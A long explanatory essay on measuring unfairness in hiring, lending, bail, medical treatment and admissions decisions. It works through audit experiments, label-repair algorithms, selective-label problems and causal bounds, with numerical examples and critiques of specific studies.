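Kline and Walters find that most employers barely discriminate and a few discriminate heavily. In their preferred model, 17% of employers discriminate by race. An auditor who sent ten applications to each job could identify 7% to 10% of those employers while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the rest. The usual statistical rule is to accuse an employer when its replies would have less than a 1% chance under equal treatment. This produces more accusations, but most of them are wrong.

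Auditors can learn more about a large company by applying to many of its jobs. For *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 applications to large American companies. They sampled 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and tried to send eight applications to each job. If a quarter of applications get a reply, and the replies are independent, the estimated racial gap at one job has a standard error of about 31 percentage points. For a company that receives 1,000 applications, the standard error is 2.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a large gap at one company, but it still doesn't show which of the company's refusals were wrong.

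A gap measured in one kind of job may not apply to another. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 points lower than White men's in management, but only 1.7 points lower in office and administrative support. An analyst who corrected management records with the office figure would leave most of the bias in place.

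Braun and colleagues also assigned credentials at random. In jobs where employers can rely on verifiable criteria, an internship with client contact narrowed the gap between White men and other applicants by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. In jobs that depend more on subjective judgement, neither detectably changed the gap. These results are another reason to doubt the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues' method requires, that résumé quality doesn't affect discrimination.

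### Age discrimination as training data

In an audit of age discrimination published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, security and cleaning across 11 American cities. The applicants were aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66. Callback rates were 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest group than for the youngest.

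*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) treats these results as a firm's hiring records and trains models to imitate the employers. It merges the two older groups.

| Group | Applications | Callbacks | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 13,401 | 2,505 | 18.7% |
| Older | 25,532 | 3,587 | 14.0% |

If the fair rate was 18.7% and every error went against older applicants, employers wrongly refused about 1,190 of them. If it was 14.0% and every error favoured younger applicants, employers wrongly called about 620 of them. The gap is the same in both cases, but the first involves almost twice as many wrong decisions.

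Comparable applications are harder to write when applicants differ in age than when they differ in race. Employers expect a 65-year-old to have a longer work history than a 30-year-old, so researchers must decide how much history to give each applicant. The claim that the groups deserve equal callback rates depends on that choice as well as on random assignment.

### How forty labels can triple a gap

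Sariola and colleagues measure fairness mainly by the gap in false positive rates, which is the younger group's rate minus the older group's. A false positive is an applicant whom the model selects for a callback despite a negative label. A positive gap means that undeserving younger applicants get callbacks more often than undeserving older ones. The researchers use a small invented case to show how much the labels matter.

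| | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled no, before correction | 100 | 100 | |
| Of these, called by the model | 30 | 20 | |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Labelled no, after correction | 120 | 80 | |
| Of these, called by the model | 45 | 5 | |
| False positive rate | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |

The correction changes 20 younger applicants from yes to no. The model had called 15 of them, so its false positives in that group rise from 30 to 45. The correction also changes 20 older applicants from no to yes. The model had called 15 of these too, so its false positives in the older group fall from 20 to 5. The gap triples although the model's predictions stay the same.

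The case also shows a weakness in the measure. The older group's rate falls because the model called 15 of the 20 older applicants whom employers had wrongly refused. Suppose it had refused all 20 again and called 20 undeserving older applicants instead. The older group's rate would then be 20/80 = 0.25, and the gap would be only 0.125. By this measure, a model that repeats every wrongful refusal looks fairer than one that overturns three quarters of them. An auditor also needs to compare how many deserving people the model calls in each group.

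### Finding the most suspect labels

Real data don't come with a list of the labels to correct, so Sariola and colleagues estimate which ones age affected most. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the rest of the application.
2. Predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The first prediction minus the second is the estimated age effect.
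3. Find the younger applicant with a callback who has the largest age effect, and change that label to no.
4. Find an older applicant without a callback whose age probably made the difference, and change that label to yes.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until both groups have the same callback rate.

The second step resembles the test in which Isley and colleagues swapped the gender of admissions candidates, but here it is used to choose which training labels to change.

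The fourth step of the published algorithm picks the older applicant with the smallest age effect, but under the researchers' definition, the applicants most harmed by age have the largest effect. This may be only a misprint, but if the software does the same, it relabels the older applicants who were least likely to have suffered from age bias.

Even with the right sign, the repair can't identify wrong decisions with much confidence. Suppose that, with the same file, a younger applicant has a 30% chance of a callback and an older one has an 18% chance, a large effect by the standards of these data. Assume also that being younger never prevents a callback. Then a younger applicant who got a callback has a 40% chance of having got it because of age (12 out of 30), while an older applicant who got none has only a 15% chance of having been denied one because of age (12 out of 82). The algorithm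 would still change both labels completely, although each decision was probably unaffected by age.

The estimates are also weak. On the original data, the forest ranked a random applicant who got a callback above a random applicant who did not only 57.6% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Its 18 inputs include the occupation and the applicant's location but nothing that identifies the employer. If age discrimination varies between employers as much as racial discrimination did in Kline and Walters' data, these inputs omit most of the evidence about which refusals were unfair.

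The forest also uses the résumé's type, whose categories include young, middle and old. Sariola and colleagues describe each applicant's "virtual twin" as identical except for age, so an older applicant's younger twin would keep an "old" résumé. If the data contain few or no younger applicants with "old" résumés, the forest has little basis for its prediction for the twin. It may also have learned part of the age effect from the résumé type, and the comparison would leave that part out.

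The algorithm also sets a fair callback rate, which the experiment doesn't determine. It changes one label in each group at a time, so the total number of callbacks stays the same. With the counts in the table, the two groups' rates meet at 15.6% after about 408 swaps. If the researchers had sent equal numbers of younger and older applications and each group's callback rate had stayed the same, the rates would have met at 16.4%.

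### What the repaired labels revealed

Sariola and colleagues compared this repair with a common remedy, which randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks until both groups have the same callback rate. With the full dataset, that means deleting about 6,300 people. The remedy equalises the rates without identifying which refusals were unfair. On average, it multiplies every older applicant's odds of a callback by the same number, much like Jiang and Nachum's reweighting.

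The researchers tested each model on data held back from training, always calling back the 16% of applicants it scored highest. A random forest trained on the original data had a gap of 0.038 against older applicants. The table shows the results after the two remedies, first for the original data and then for a version in which the researchers widened the callback gap to ten points.

| Training data | Test labels | Original data | Wider callback gap |
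|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 | 0.049 |

When tested on the original labels, deletion seemed to overcorrect slightly and favour older applicants, but on the repaired labels the model still disadvantaged them. With a neural network, the gap on repaired labels was 0.095, which is the source of the study's headline figure of roughly 10%. Repairing the training data as well cut the forest's gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017. The model's ability to rank applicants fell by about one percentage point with the original data and about two with the wider gap.

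The first reversal is plausible. When a model calls an older applicant whom employers unfairly refused, the original labels count that as a mistake in the applicant's favour. But corrected labels can't explain the whole change. After 408 swaps there would be 11,304 younger and 21,537 older applicants with a no. Even if the model had called every relabelled person in both groups, the gap could have risen by at most

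408/11,304 + 408/21,537 = 0.055

The reported rise is 0.073. Perhaps the researchers trained separate models for the two tests, or the software differs from the published description. The sign could still have changed, but the exact size of the change needs checking.

### How much of the improvement is built in?

The same method of estimating age effects determines which labels to change in both the training and test data. If it mistakenly estimates the largest effects for applicants who list volunteering, it will change many volunteers' labels in both sets, and a model trained on the first set will learn to predict the mistakes in the second. An unknown part of the fall from 0.042 to 0.017 therefore reflects the model's agreement with the repair method.

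Audit data allow a check that needs no repaired labels. Since the two groups' applications are comparable, an even-handed model should call the same share of each. The −0.031 suggests that the model trained on equalised data would nearly pass, or even favour older applicants, because about 84% of all applicants were originally labelled no. A model could pass this check and still call the wrong older people, but the result wouldn't depend on guesses about individual decisions. A simulation with known fair labels, which Sariola and colleagues recommend as future work, would test those guesses too.

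Their test with a wider gap has a further problem. They widened the gap by deleting random older applicants who had received callbacks, about 1,500 in the full dataset. The deleted applicants probably deserved their callbacks, so the remaining older applicants are no longer as deserving as the younger ones, and equal callback rates are the wrong target. Changing those callbacks to refusals instead would have increased discrimination without making the groups unequal in merit.

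The last experiment made the age groups differ. Applicants who listed Spanish got more callbacks, and in the original data Spanish was equally common at every age. The researchers deleted applicants to create versions in which Spanish was more common among the young. In the most extreme version, 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed it. The table shows the gaps in that version for models trained on data equalised by deletion.

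| Model | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.08 | 0.145 |
| Neural network | −0.11 | 0.27 |

In one place, the paper describes the 0.27 gap as discrimination against younger applicants, but by its own definition a positive gap means discrimination against older ones. Repairing both sets of labels gave the smallest gap on repaired test data, though the gap still favoured younger applicants in the extreme version.

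Sariola and colleagues take this as a warning about ordinary hiring records, in which qualifications are often correlated with age, but it is also a warning about their repair. Suppose Spanish is useful in the job, and fair callback rates are 20% for applicants who speak it and 15% for those who don't. With the 90–10 split, the fair rates are 19.5% for younger applicants and 15.5% for older ones. The algorithm would keep changing labels until the two rates were equal, even if no employer had treated anyone unfairly. A firm that applied it to its own files would need to know how much of the gap its applicants' qualifications justified. An audit avoids this problem only by making the applicants comparable.

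### What fictitious applicants can't show

A fictitious applicant never does the job, so an audit can't show whether a callback was deserved. It compares how employers treat two groups, but employers may treat both badly. For instance, if employers reject everyone with a gap in their work history, an age audit that gives both groups the same gaps will find no bias, even though real applicants of different ages may not have the same gaps.

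*Testing discrimination in practice* argues that audits probably understate unfairness because most of them hold related characteristics constant to test whether a decision maker responds directly to a sensitive attribute. In one study it describes, 38 people bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. They wore similar clothes and followed a script, but the dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to White men. The researchers didn't try to remove differences in accent. One could object that accent is a separate characteristic, or reply that reacting to a Black buyer's accent is part of racial discrimination, and what the $1,100 difference measures depends on which view one takes.

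Résumé experiments also measure only callbacks, not hires. Suppose employers call 20 of 100 younger applicants and 15 of 100 older ones, then hire 8 of the younger applicants and 3 of the older ones. Older applicants get 25% fewer callbacks but 63% fewer jobs, and the experiment measures only the first gap. Interviews could also narrow the gap, if employers abandon their first impressions when they meet people.

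A missed callback can affect an applicant long after that hiring round. Braun and colleagues cite research in which early refusals kept Black applicants from gaining experience, which contributed to later gaps in hiring.

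## What if the earlier decision hid or changed the outcome?

There is no repayment record for a fictitious applicant or for a real one whom the bank refused. If the right decision is to lend to people who would repay, the bank can check its decisions only for the people it lent to.

Suppose the bank approves 40% of the applicants in group B, and 90% of those borrowers repay. Then 36% of the group have repaid, 4% have defaulted, and 60% never had a loan. The repayment rate for the whole group is 36% if none of the 60% would have repaid, and 96% if all of them would have. In group A, the bank approves 80% of the applicants, and 90% of those borrowers also repay, so the rate for the whole group is between 72% and 92%.

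Each range is as wide as the share of applicants the bank refused, so the bank knows least about the group it refused most often. More records of the same kind won't narrow the ranges. Group A's rate could be anywhere from 24 points lower to 56 points higher than group B's.

The same uncertainty affects equal opportunity, the rule that the same share of creditworthy people in each group should get a loan. For every 100 applicants in group B, the bank lent to 36 creditworthy people, but anywhere from 36 to 96 applicants may have been creditworthy. The share of creditworthy people who got a loan is therefore between 37.5% and 100%. In group A it is between 78% and 100%. An analyst who looked only at borrowers would find 100% in both groups, because everyone in that sample got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured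 this way is always zero.

### If the file contains everything relevant

The bank can replace the range with a single number if it assumes that, among people with the same file, its decisions were unrelated to who would repay. Statisticians call the unseen outcomes "missing at random" in this case, although the bank may have refused people by strict rules. Suppose group B has 1,000 applicants with two kinds of file.

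| | Strong file | Weak file |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Approved | 300 | 100 |
| Repaid | 285 | 75 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 95% | 75% |

Under the assumption, refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as borrowers with the same kind of file. The repayment rate for the whole group is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

But the bank lent to only one in six people with weak files, and loan officers may have picked those who made a good impression in an interview that nobody recorded. If only half of the other 500 would have repaid, the true rate is 70.5%, and the table would look the same. The method also needs some borrowers with each kind of file. If the bank had never lent to anyone with a weak file, there would be no 75% repayment rate to apply to the rest.

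### Lenient and strict judges

Sometimes a lenient decision-maker reveals outcomes that a strict one hides. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A strict judge releases 60% before trial, and 20% of those released miss their court date or get arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. If this judge had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been between 12% and 52%. A lenient judge releases 90%, and 25% of those released commit misconduct, so the range is 22.5% to 32.5%. Because the two judges have similar defendants, the narrower range applies to both groups.

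An analyst who wants a single number can extend the trend in a straight line. The misconduct rate rose from 20% to 25% as the release rate rose from 60% to 90%, which gives an estimate of 26.7% at full release. This assumes the trend continues among the defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied this idea to New York City, starting from 1,458,056 court hearings between 2008 and 2013. The city assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, but the groups' average risk of misconduct might have differed. No judge released everyone, so the researchers estimated each group's average risk by extrapolating from the most lenient judges.

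The average risk is enough to separate the two explanations. Here is an invented judge with 100 defendants from each group:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 84 | 71 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 12 | 15 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released (estimated) | 20 | 30 |
| Share released, among those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 50% |
| Share released, among those who would not | 90% | 80% |

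The gap in release rates is 13 points. It is 10 points among people who would behave the same way, and the other 3 points come from the difference in average risk.

In New York, the researchers' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They also estimate that at least 87% of judges treated equally risky Black and White defendants differently. Comparing only defendants with similar criminal histories and charges would have reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues argue that such a comparison hides part of the problem, because a judge who relies heavily on criminal history can disadvantage Black defendants who are no riskier than White ones.

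The researchers' measure depends partly on where police patrol because it is based on arrests, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the estimated risks. Their figure covers only the judges' contribution to the disparity, and it was similar under other definitions of misconduct.

The choice of outcome can change whether a study finds bias. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues compared loan examiners at a lender that assigned applicants to them almost at random. They estimated the profit on borderline applicants, whose approval depended on which examiner they got. They found bias against immigrants and older people when they measured long-run profit, but not when they used the short-run outcome by which the firm judged its examiners.

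### Approving some applicants at random

The bank in the first example could also lend to a random 100 of the people in group B whom it would normally refuse. If 70 of them repay, the estimated rate for the whole group is 36% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%, with a standard error of just under three points. This estimate replaces a range 60 points wide. The bank would lose money on the 30 defaults, and some of them would also hurt the borrowers.

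A panel of experts can't supply the same information. It can re-read the refused applications and find those that met the bank's rules on income and debt, because those facts existed when the bank decided. Unpaid tax likewise exists before an auditor looks for it. But a refused applicant never had a loan to repay, so the panel can only predict whether the applicant would have repaid one, and nobody can check that prediction. Lending the money produces the missing outcome, and choosing borrowers at random makes them representative of the applicants who don't get loans.

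Few lenders have approved applicants at random and shared the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain. The lender accepted 39,579 in the usual way, refused 18,047 and approved another 1,967 at random. An earlier paper on the same data, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), describes the last group as customers who received loans without scoring. Of the borrowers accepted in the usual way, 39% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

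In the first example, the lender accepted 69% of the ordinary applications, so between 27% and 58% of all ordinary applicants would have fallen behind. The upper figure assumes that every refused applicant would have done so, yet it is still below the random group's 66%. The random group must therefore have come from a riskier pool, or from a period when borrowers did worse. The comparison still shows that ordinary borrowers are a poor guide to that pool, but the 27-point difference doesn't measure only what the lender's selection hid.

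Kozodoi and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need random loans. They gave each refused applicant a made-up outcome, drawn at random using the default risk that an earlier scoring model had estimated. They then tested a new model on borrowers and refused applicants together, and averaged the results over many draws. Using this test to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%. Guessing outcomes to train a better model helped less. If the earlier model overestimated a group's default risk, the made-up outcomes will include too many defaults for that group.

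### Why a fair model can be unfair to everyone else

Missing outcomes can also make a fairness rule harm the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that creditworthy applicants in groups A and B have scores spread evenly from 50 to 100. In the past, the bank lent to all of these applicants in group A, but only to those scoring above 70 in group B. It now sets a cut-off for each group so that 80% of that group's past borrowers who repaid would pass.

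| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of all creditworthy applicants | 50–100 | 50–100 |
| Scores of those on record as repaying | 50–100 | 70–100 |
| Cut-off that 80% of those on record pass | 60 | 76 |
| Share of all creditworthy applicants who pass | 80% | 48% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity on the records but leaves a gap of 32 points in the population. A single cut-off of 60 would have passed 80% of each group. But it would have seemed to favour group B on the records, because everyone on record in that group scores above 70.

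Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining gap residual unfairness. Each group's figure is the share of creditworthy people who fall below the cut-off in the records minus the share who do so in the whole population. This is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 for group A and 0.20 − 0.52 = −0.32 for group B. The residual gap is group A's figure minus group B's, or 0.32. If both groups were screened, the gap depends on which group's records the screening distorted more. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the group that got less benefit of the doubt in the past is disadvantaged again.

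They tested this on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people they considered suspicious. They trained a model to predict who would turn out to be carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group among those whom police had stopped. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct. In that population, the model would wrongly target these shares of innocent people:

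| Group | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|
| White | 11% |
| Black | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% |
| Other | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 20% |

A stricter rule, which also equalised how often the model missed people with weapons, narrowed the range to 15–22%. White people still had the lowest rate and White Hispanic people the highest.

The reweighting assumes that within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble the other residents. That is doubtful because the model's inputs include officers' reasons for suspicion, which exist only for people they stopped. The reweighting corrects for where police made stops and for the racial mix of the people stopped, but not for how officers chose individuals on a particular street.

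Weights like those for an uneven audit sample can correct a bank's fairness check if the bank kept the refused applications and its files record what it based its decisions on. In the example with cut-offs, though, the bank never lent to anyone in group B with a score below 70, so no weights can make the borrowers represent those applicants.

### Proving that another rule is better

A regulator may not need to know the hidden outcomes if it can show that another rule would do better whatever they are. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out when this is possible. They count a rule's mistakes in each of the two groups and measure unfairness by the gap in approval rates. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule can improve one of these three measures without worsening another.

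Suppose the bank's current rule approves everyone with a certain kind of file, and two groups of equal size each have 100 such applicants. Past decisions revealed that 30 in each group repaid and 60 defaulted. The other 10 outcomes are unknown. The current rule does best if all 10 would have repaid, in which case it makes 60 mistakes per group. Refusing all these applicants would then make 30 + 10 = 40 mistakes per group. So refusal makes at least 20 fewer mistakes in each group, whatever the hidden outcomes are, and it lowers both groups' approval rates equally.

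The general method also assumes that every hidden outcome agrees with the current rule. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it is better whatever the hidden outcomes were. If no such rule exists, the current one may still be inefficient, but the data can't prove it. When the recorded facts explain whose outcomes are missing, the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be calculated exactly.

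The worst-case result requires every kind of file to include some people known to have repaid and some known to have defaulted, so it doesn't apply to banks that never lend to certain kinds of applicant. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026 that contains only theory, and the software and applications are still in development.

### Fairness over many rounds of lending

A bank that lends year after year can collect more outcomes. In their paper on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues first consider a bank that uses predictions to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Errors in these predictions distort the estimated repayment rate more for the group the bank refuses more often. Suppose the predictions are 10 points too low in both groups, and the bank refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B. The estimated repayment rates are then 2 points too low for A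 and 6 points too low for B, so equal prediction errors create a false gap of 4 points.

Their remedy is an algorithm that learns to lend while keeping the people it refuses similar to people it has accepted at some point, which requires sometimes accepting applicants who look risky. In a simulation, each person had a credit score from 1 to 10 that rose after a repaid loan and fell after a default. Four existing methods left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 between the groups in the share of creditworthy people who got loans. The new method reduced the gap to 0.03, slightly smaller than the 0.05 gap left by an existing method that had data on every outcome.

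However, the lender earned only about 246 units with the new method, compared with roughly 625 under the four existing methods. In a second simulation, of school admissions, no method met the target of 0.05, and the new one only matched the method with full information. Both simulations use simple rules for how people respond, so they show that exploration can work but not how much it would cost a real bank.

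### When the decision changes the outcome

Unlike a bank, a hospital sees what happens to everyone, but its own care changes what happens. Suppose that without extra care, 40 of 100 patients with complicated illnesses would need emergency admission, as would 24 of 100 other patients. The hospital has 100 places in a programme that halves the risk, and it gives them all to the first group. Its records then show 20 admissions in the first group and 24 in the second, or 44 in total.

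A model trained on these records will rate the second group as riskier. If the hospital follows its ratings, the first group will have 40 admissions and the second 12, a total of 52. The model accurately predicts outcomes under the old decisions, but the hospital needed to know what would happen without treatment.

To separate the two, statisticians give each person an outcome for each possible decision. Y(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment or loan, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. For the first group of patients, Y(1) averages 20% and Y(0) averages 40%. The records contain only one of these outcomes for each person. A bank needs Y(1), whether an applicant would repay if granted a loan. A hospital that treats the sickest patients first needs Y(0), and a hospital that wants to do the most good needs the difference between Y(1) and Y(0). The decision also has to be defined specifically,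 since someone might repay a loan at 8% interest but not at 20%.

Researchers can estimate the average of Y(0) from untreated patients if the file contains everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if some patients with each kind of file went untreated. The first condition is unnecessary when a programme has more eligible patients than places and chooses among them by lottery, because the losers' outcomes show what would have happened to the winners without treatment. Researchers can also use data from before the treatment existed, when everybody's outcome was Y(0).

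### Before and after Paxlovid

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, used such earlier data to study whether patients who would have died without Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, were equally likely to get it, whatever their race. Nobody can identify these patients individually. The earlier data show how many patients with a given file died, and the later data show how many with that file got the drug, but neither shows both for the same patient.

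The two totals still limit the answer. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the 50 could have survived without it, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90, or 44% to 56%.

Details in the file can narrow the range. Suppose 30 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 30. They might have treated all of the patients who would have died, or none of them. Now suppose the file shows that, in a group of 30 older patients, 27 would have died without treatment and 27 were treated. Only three of the older patients would have survived without treatment, so at least 24 of the 27 treated must have been patients who would have died. Doctors therefore treated at least 24 of the 30 patients who would have died, or 80%.

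With Paxlovid, this calculation revealed nothing. Few patients would have died, and doctors treated more people than that, so the treated could have included all of those who would have died or none of them. The researchers therefore limited how much doctors could have known beyond the file. Let r be the chance of treatment for patients who would survive without the drug, divided by the chance for patients with the same file who would die. They assumed that r lies between 1/γ and γ. If π is the share treated among people with a given file and μ is the share who would die untreated, the share treated among those who would die is

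π / [μ + r(1 − μ)]

Suppose doctors treat 10% of one group and 13% of another, and 2% of each would die without the drug. With γ = 1.11, the share treated among those who would die without it is between 9.0% and 11.1% in the first group and between 11.7% and 14.4% in the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the second group is better served as long as γ is at most 1.11.

The study used records of about 7.1 million patients with confirmed COVID-19 from 76 American centres, and analysed eligible patients outside hospital. Among those who would have died without Paxlovid, Black patients were less likely to get it than White patients for γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients for γ up to 1.21. To judge whether these values are large, the researchers left diabetes out of the data and measured its effect on treatment, which corresponded to a γ of 1.09. An unrecorded factor would have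 to affect treatment more than diabetes did to explain either gap.

The gap between Black and White patients passes this test only narrowly. One somewhat stronger factor, or several weaker ones together, could account for it. The method also assumes that patients with the same file had the same risk of death without treatment throughout the period, which is doubtful for COVID-19 because of new variants and vaccines. If these cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, the comparison would barely change, but it could be wrong if they cut risk more for some kinds of patient than for others within a racial group.

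### Who benefits from a programme?

Some programmes aim to reach the people they would help, who aren't always those at the highest risk. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impact of Personalized Interventions*, show that even a randomised trial can't identify the people a programme would help. Suppose 55% of people who receive job training find work, compared with 40% of those who don't. The training may have helped 15% and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 55% and kept another 40% from finding work they would otherwise have found. The trial would give the same result in both cases, because nobody can both have the training and go without it.

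If the training never harms anyone, the share of people it helps equals the average gain. We can then check fairness by comparing what share of the people who would benefit are selected in each group. Suppose an agency offers training to half of each group, and the average gain is 15 percentage points in both. In group A, the gain is 24 points among those selected and 6 among the others. Of every 100 people, the training would help 15, and 12 of them are selected, so the agency reaches 80% of the people it could help. In group B, the gains are 18 and 12 points, so the agency reaches 60%.

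No trial can confirm that the training harms nobody, so Kallus and Zhou also calculate ranges for cases in which it harms some people. If up to 5% of people with any given file miss out on a job because of the training, the agency still reaches a smaller share of those it could help in group B (between 51% and 66%) than in group A (between 69% and 83%).

### When decisions hide outcomes and change behaviour

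Lending decisions can both hide and change outcomes. A bank never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, and applicants may change their habits, or just their paperwork, in response to its model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) studies what happens when such a bank keeps retraining its model. If the bank could see every outcome, and people's behaviour didn't react too strongly to the model, retraining would settle on a stable model that fits the behaviour it causes. Retraining only on accepted applicants can instead lead to a model as far from the stable one as the range of possible models allows.

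The proof uses a simple case in which behaviour doesn't change. Every applicant would repay, but 90% have a characteristic x = −1 and 10% have x = 1. The model's score is a weight times x, and the weight can't be negative. If the bank could see every outcome, the best weight would be zero, which treats everyone alike and approves them all. But if the bank starts with any positive weight, it lends only to people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes the weight as high as it can go. The bank permanently refuses nine tenths of its applicants, although all would have repaid. Most real models are more flexible than this one, but their training data can also lack outcomes for the people who were refused.

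The paper's remedy gives each refused applicant a range of possible repayment chances, based on similar people the bank accepted, and trains the model against a worst case within those ranges. Suppose the chance of repayment can't change by more than 15 percentage points for each unit of credit score. If borrowers at one score repay half the time, applicants two units lower must have between a 20% and an 80% chance of repaying. Each new model may accept different people, which can narrow the ranges further.

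In a simulated lending market with 100,000 people in each of 400 rounds, these ranges shrank to an average width of about 0.08. The bank's final model performed nearly as well as one trained on every outcome. A model retrained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the stable model, and adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped.

The main experiments gave the bank the correct limit of 0.15. Setting it 50% too high or too low made almost no difference to the model's losses in this market. A real bank would have to find the limit itself, and if it accepts only people above a cut-off, it can't learn from their records how quickly repayment declines below the cut-off. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues therefore estimated the limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

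## Who decides what score a person deserves?

The entrance score an applicant deserved depends on what a score "without bias" means. It could mean a score without prejudice in the decision, without error in measuring the trait, or without the earlier disadvantages that shaped the trait. A university therefore can't find out the deserved score just by waiting, the way a bank can wait to see whether a borrower repays.

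### One student, three fair scores

*BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) uses the SAT, an American university entrance test, as an example. It cites research in which Black students were less likely than White students to take on the cost of retaking the test. Retaking it usually raises the score, so part of the racial gap in scores comes from who can afford to do so.

Suppose a student gets 1200 at her only attempt, and her family can't pay for another. An admissions officer who distrusts her school rates her at 1150. Applicants as skilled as she is who take the test twice and submit the better result average 1240. With the teaching that better-off students had, she would have become more skilled and reached 1300. (All four numbers are invented.)

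| What the fair score leaves out | Name used here | Fair score | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's prejudice | Unprejudiced score | 1200 | −50 |
| Prejudice and the missed second attempt | Accurate score | 1240 | −90 |
| Both of these and the poorer schooling | Equal-start score | 1300 | −150 |

If the university admits everyone above 1220, the student gets in with her accurate score but not with her unprejudiced score. If the cut-off is 1250, only her equal-start score is high enough. Her recorded score is 1150 in every case, so an analyst who estimates "the bias" has to say which fair score the estimate refers to.

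Part of the benefit of a second attempt is luck. If a student's results vary between sittings with a standard deviation of 40 points, the better of two will on average be about 23 points (40/√π) above that student's mean, even if the student learned nothing in between. The university could add 40 points to the scores of students who sat the test once, or count only first attempts. Both policies treat equally skilled students alike, though they put the scores at different levels.

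It isn't always clear what counts as measurement error. Binkyte and colleagues cite a study in which girls scored about 30 points lower than boys on the SAT despite getting better grades at school. The study attributed the gap to stress and test anxiety. If the university wants to predict how students will do in coursework, exam anxiety distorts the measurement, but someone hiring for a job that requires calm under pressure may want the score to reflect that anxiety.

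### Correcting the test but not the schooling

Binkyte and colleagues' method aims for the accurate score. It needs outside information about how people of known skill score on the test. Researchers could get this by examining some students in depth and comparing the findings with their SAT results. Here is a simplified case with two levels of skill and a pass mark of 1200.

| | Students who could retake | Students who sat once |
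|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled students who pass | 90% | 70% |
| Other students who pass | 30% | 10% |
| All students who pass | 54% | 28% |
| Highly skilled students in the group (calculated) | 40% | 30% |
| Highly skilled students among those who pass (calculated) | 67% | 75% |

The first two rows come from the in-depth examinations and the third from the university's records. If p is the share of highly skilled students among those who sat once, then 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.28, so p is 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the last row: 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.28 = 75%. A pass is stronger evidence of skill when the student had only one attempt. When there are many levels of skill, Binkyte and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a guess about how skill is distributed, uses it to estimate each person's skill, updates the guess, and repeats.

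They store the first two rows instead of the last because the first two are more likely to hold elsewhere. At a university where 60% of the students who took the test once are highly skilled, a pass from that group would indicate high skill 91% of the time, even though the test works the same way.

The correction reduces the gap between the groups from 26 points in pass rates to 10 points in skill. Binkyte and colleagues deliberately allow for real differences between groups, because a method that assumed equal skill or equal health could misjudge individuals. But if poorer schooling caused the remaining 10 points, someone who wants equal-start scores will think the correction doesn't go far enough.

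### Desert, opportunity and earlier injustice

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963) that people deserve things because of facts about themselves, such as what they have done or what they are like. Which facts matter depends on the thing deserved. Someone can deserve a high grade because they performed well, or compensation because they were injured. On this view, the student may deserve both a 1240 and some compensation for her schooling, but it doesn't follow that the compensation should be a higher score.

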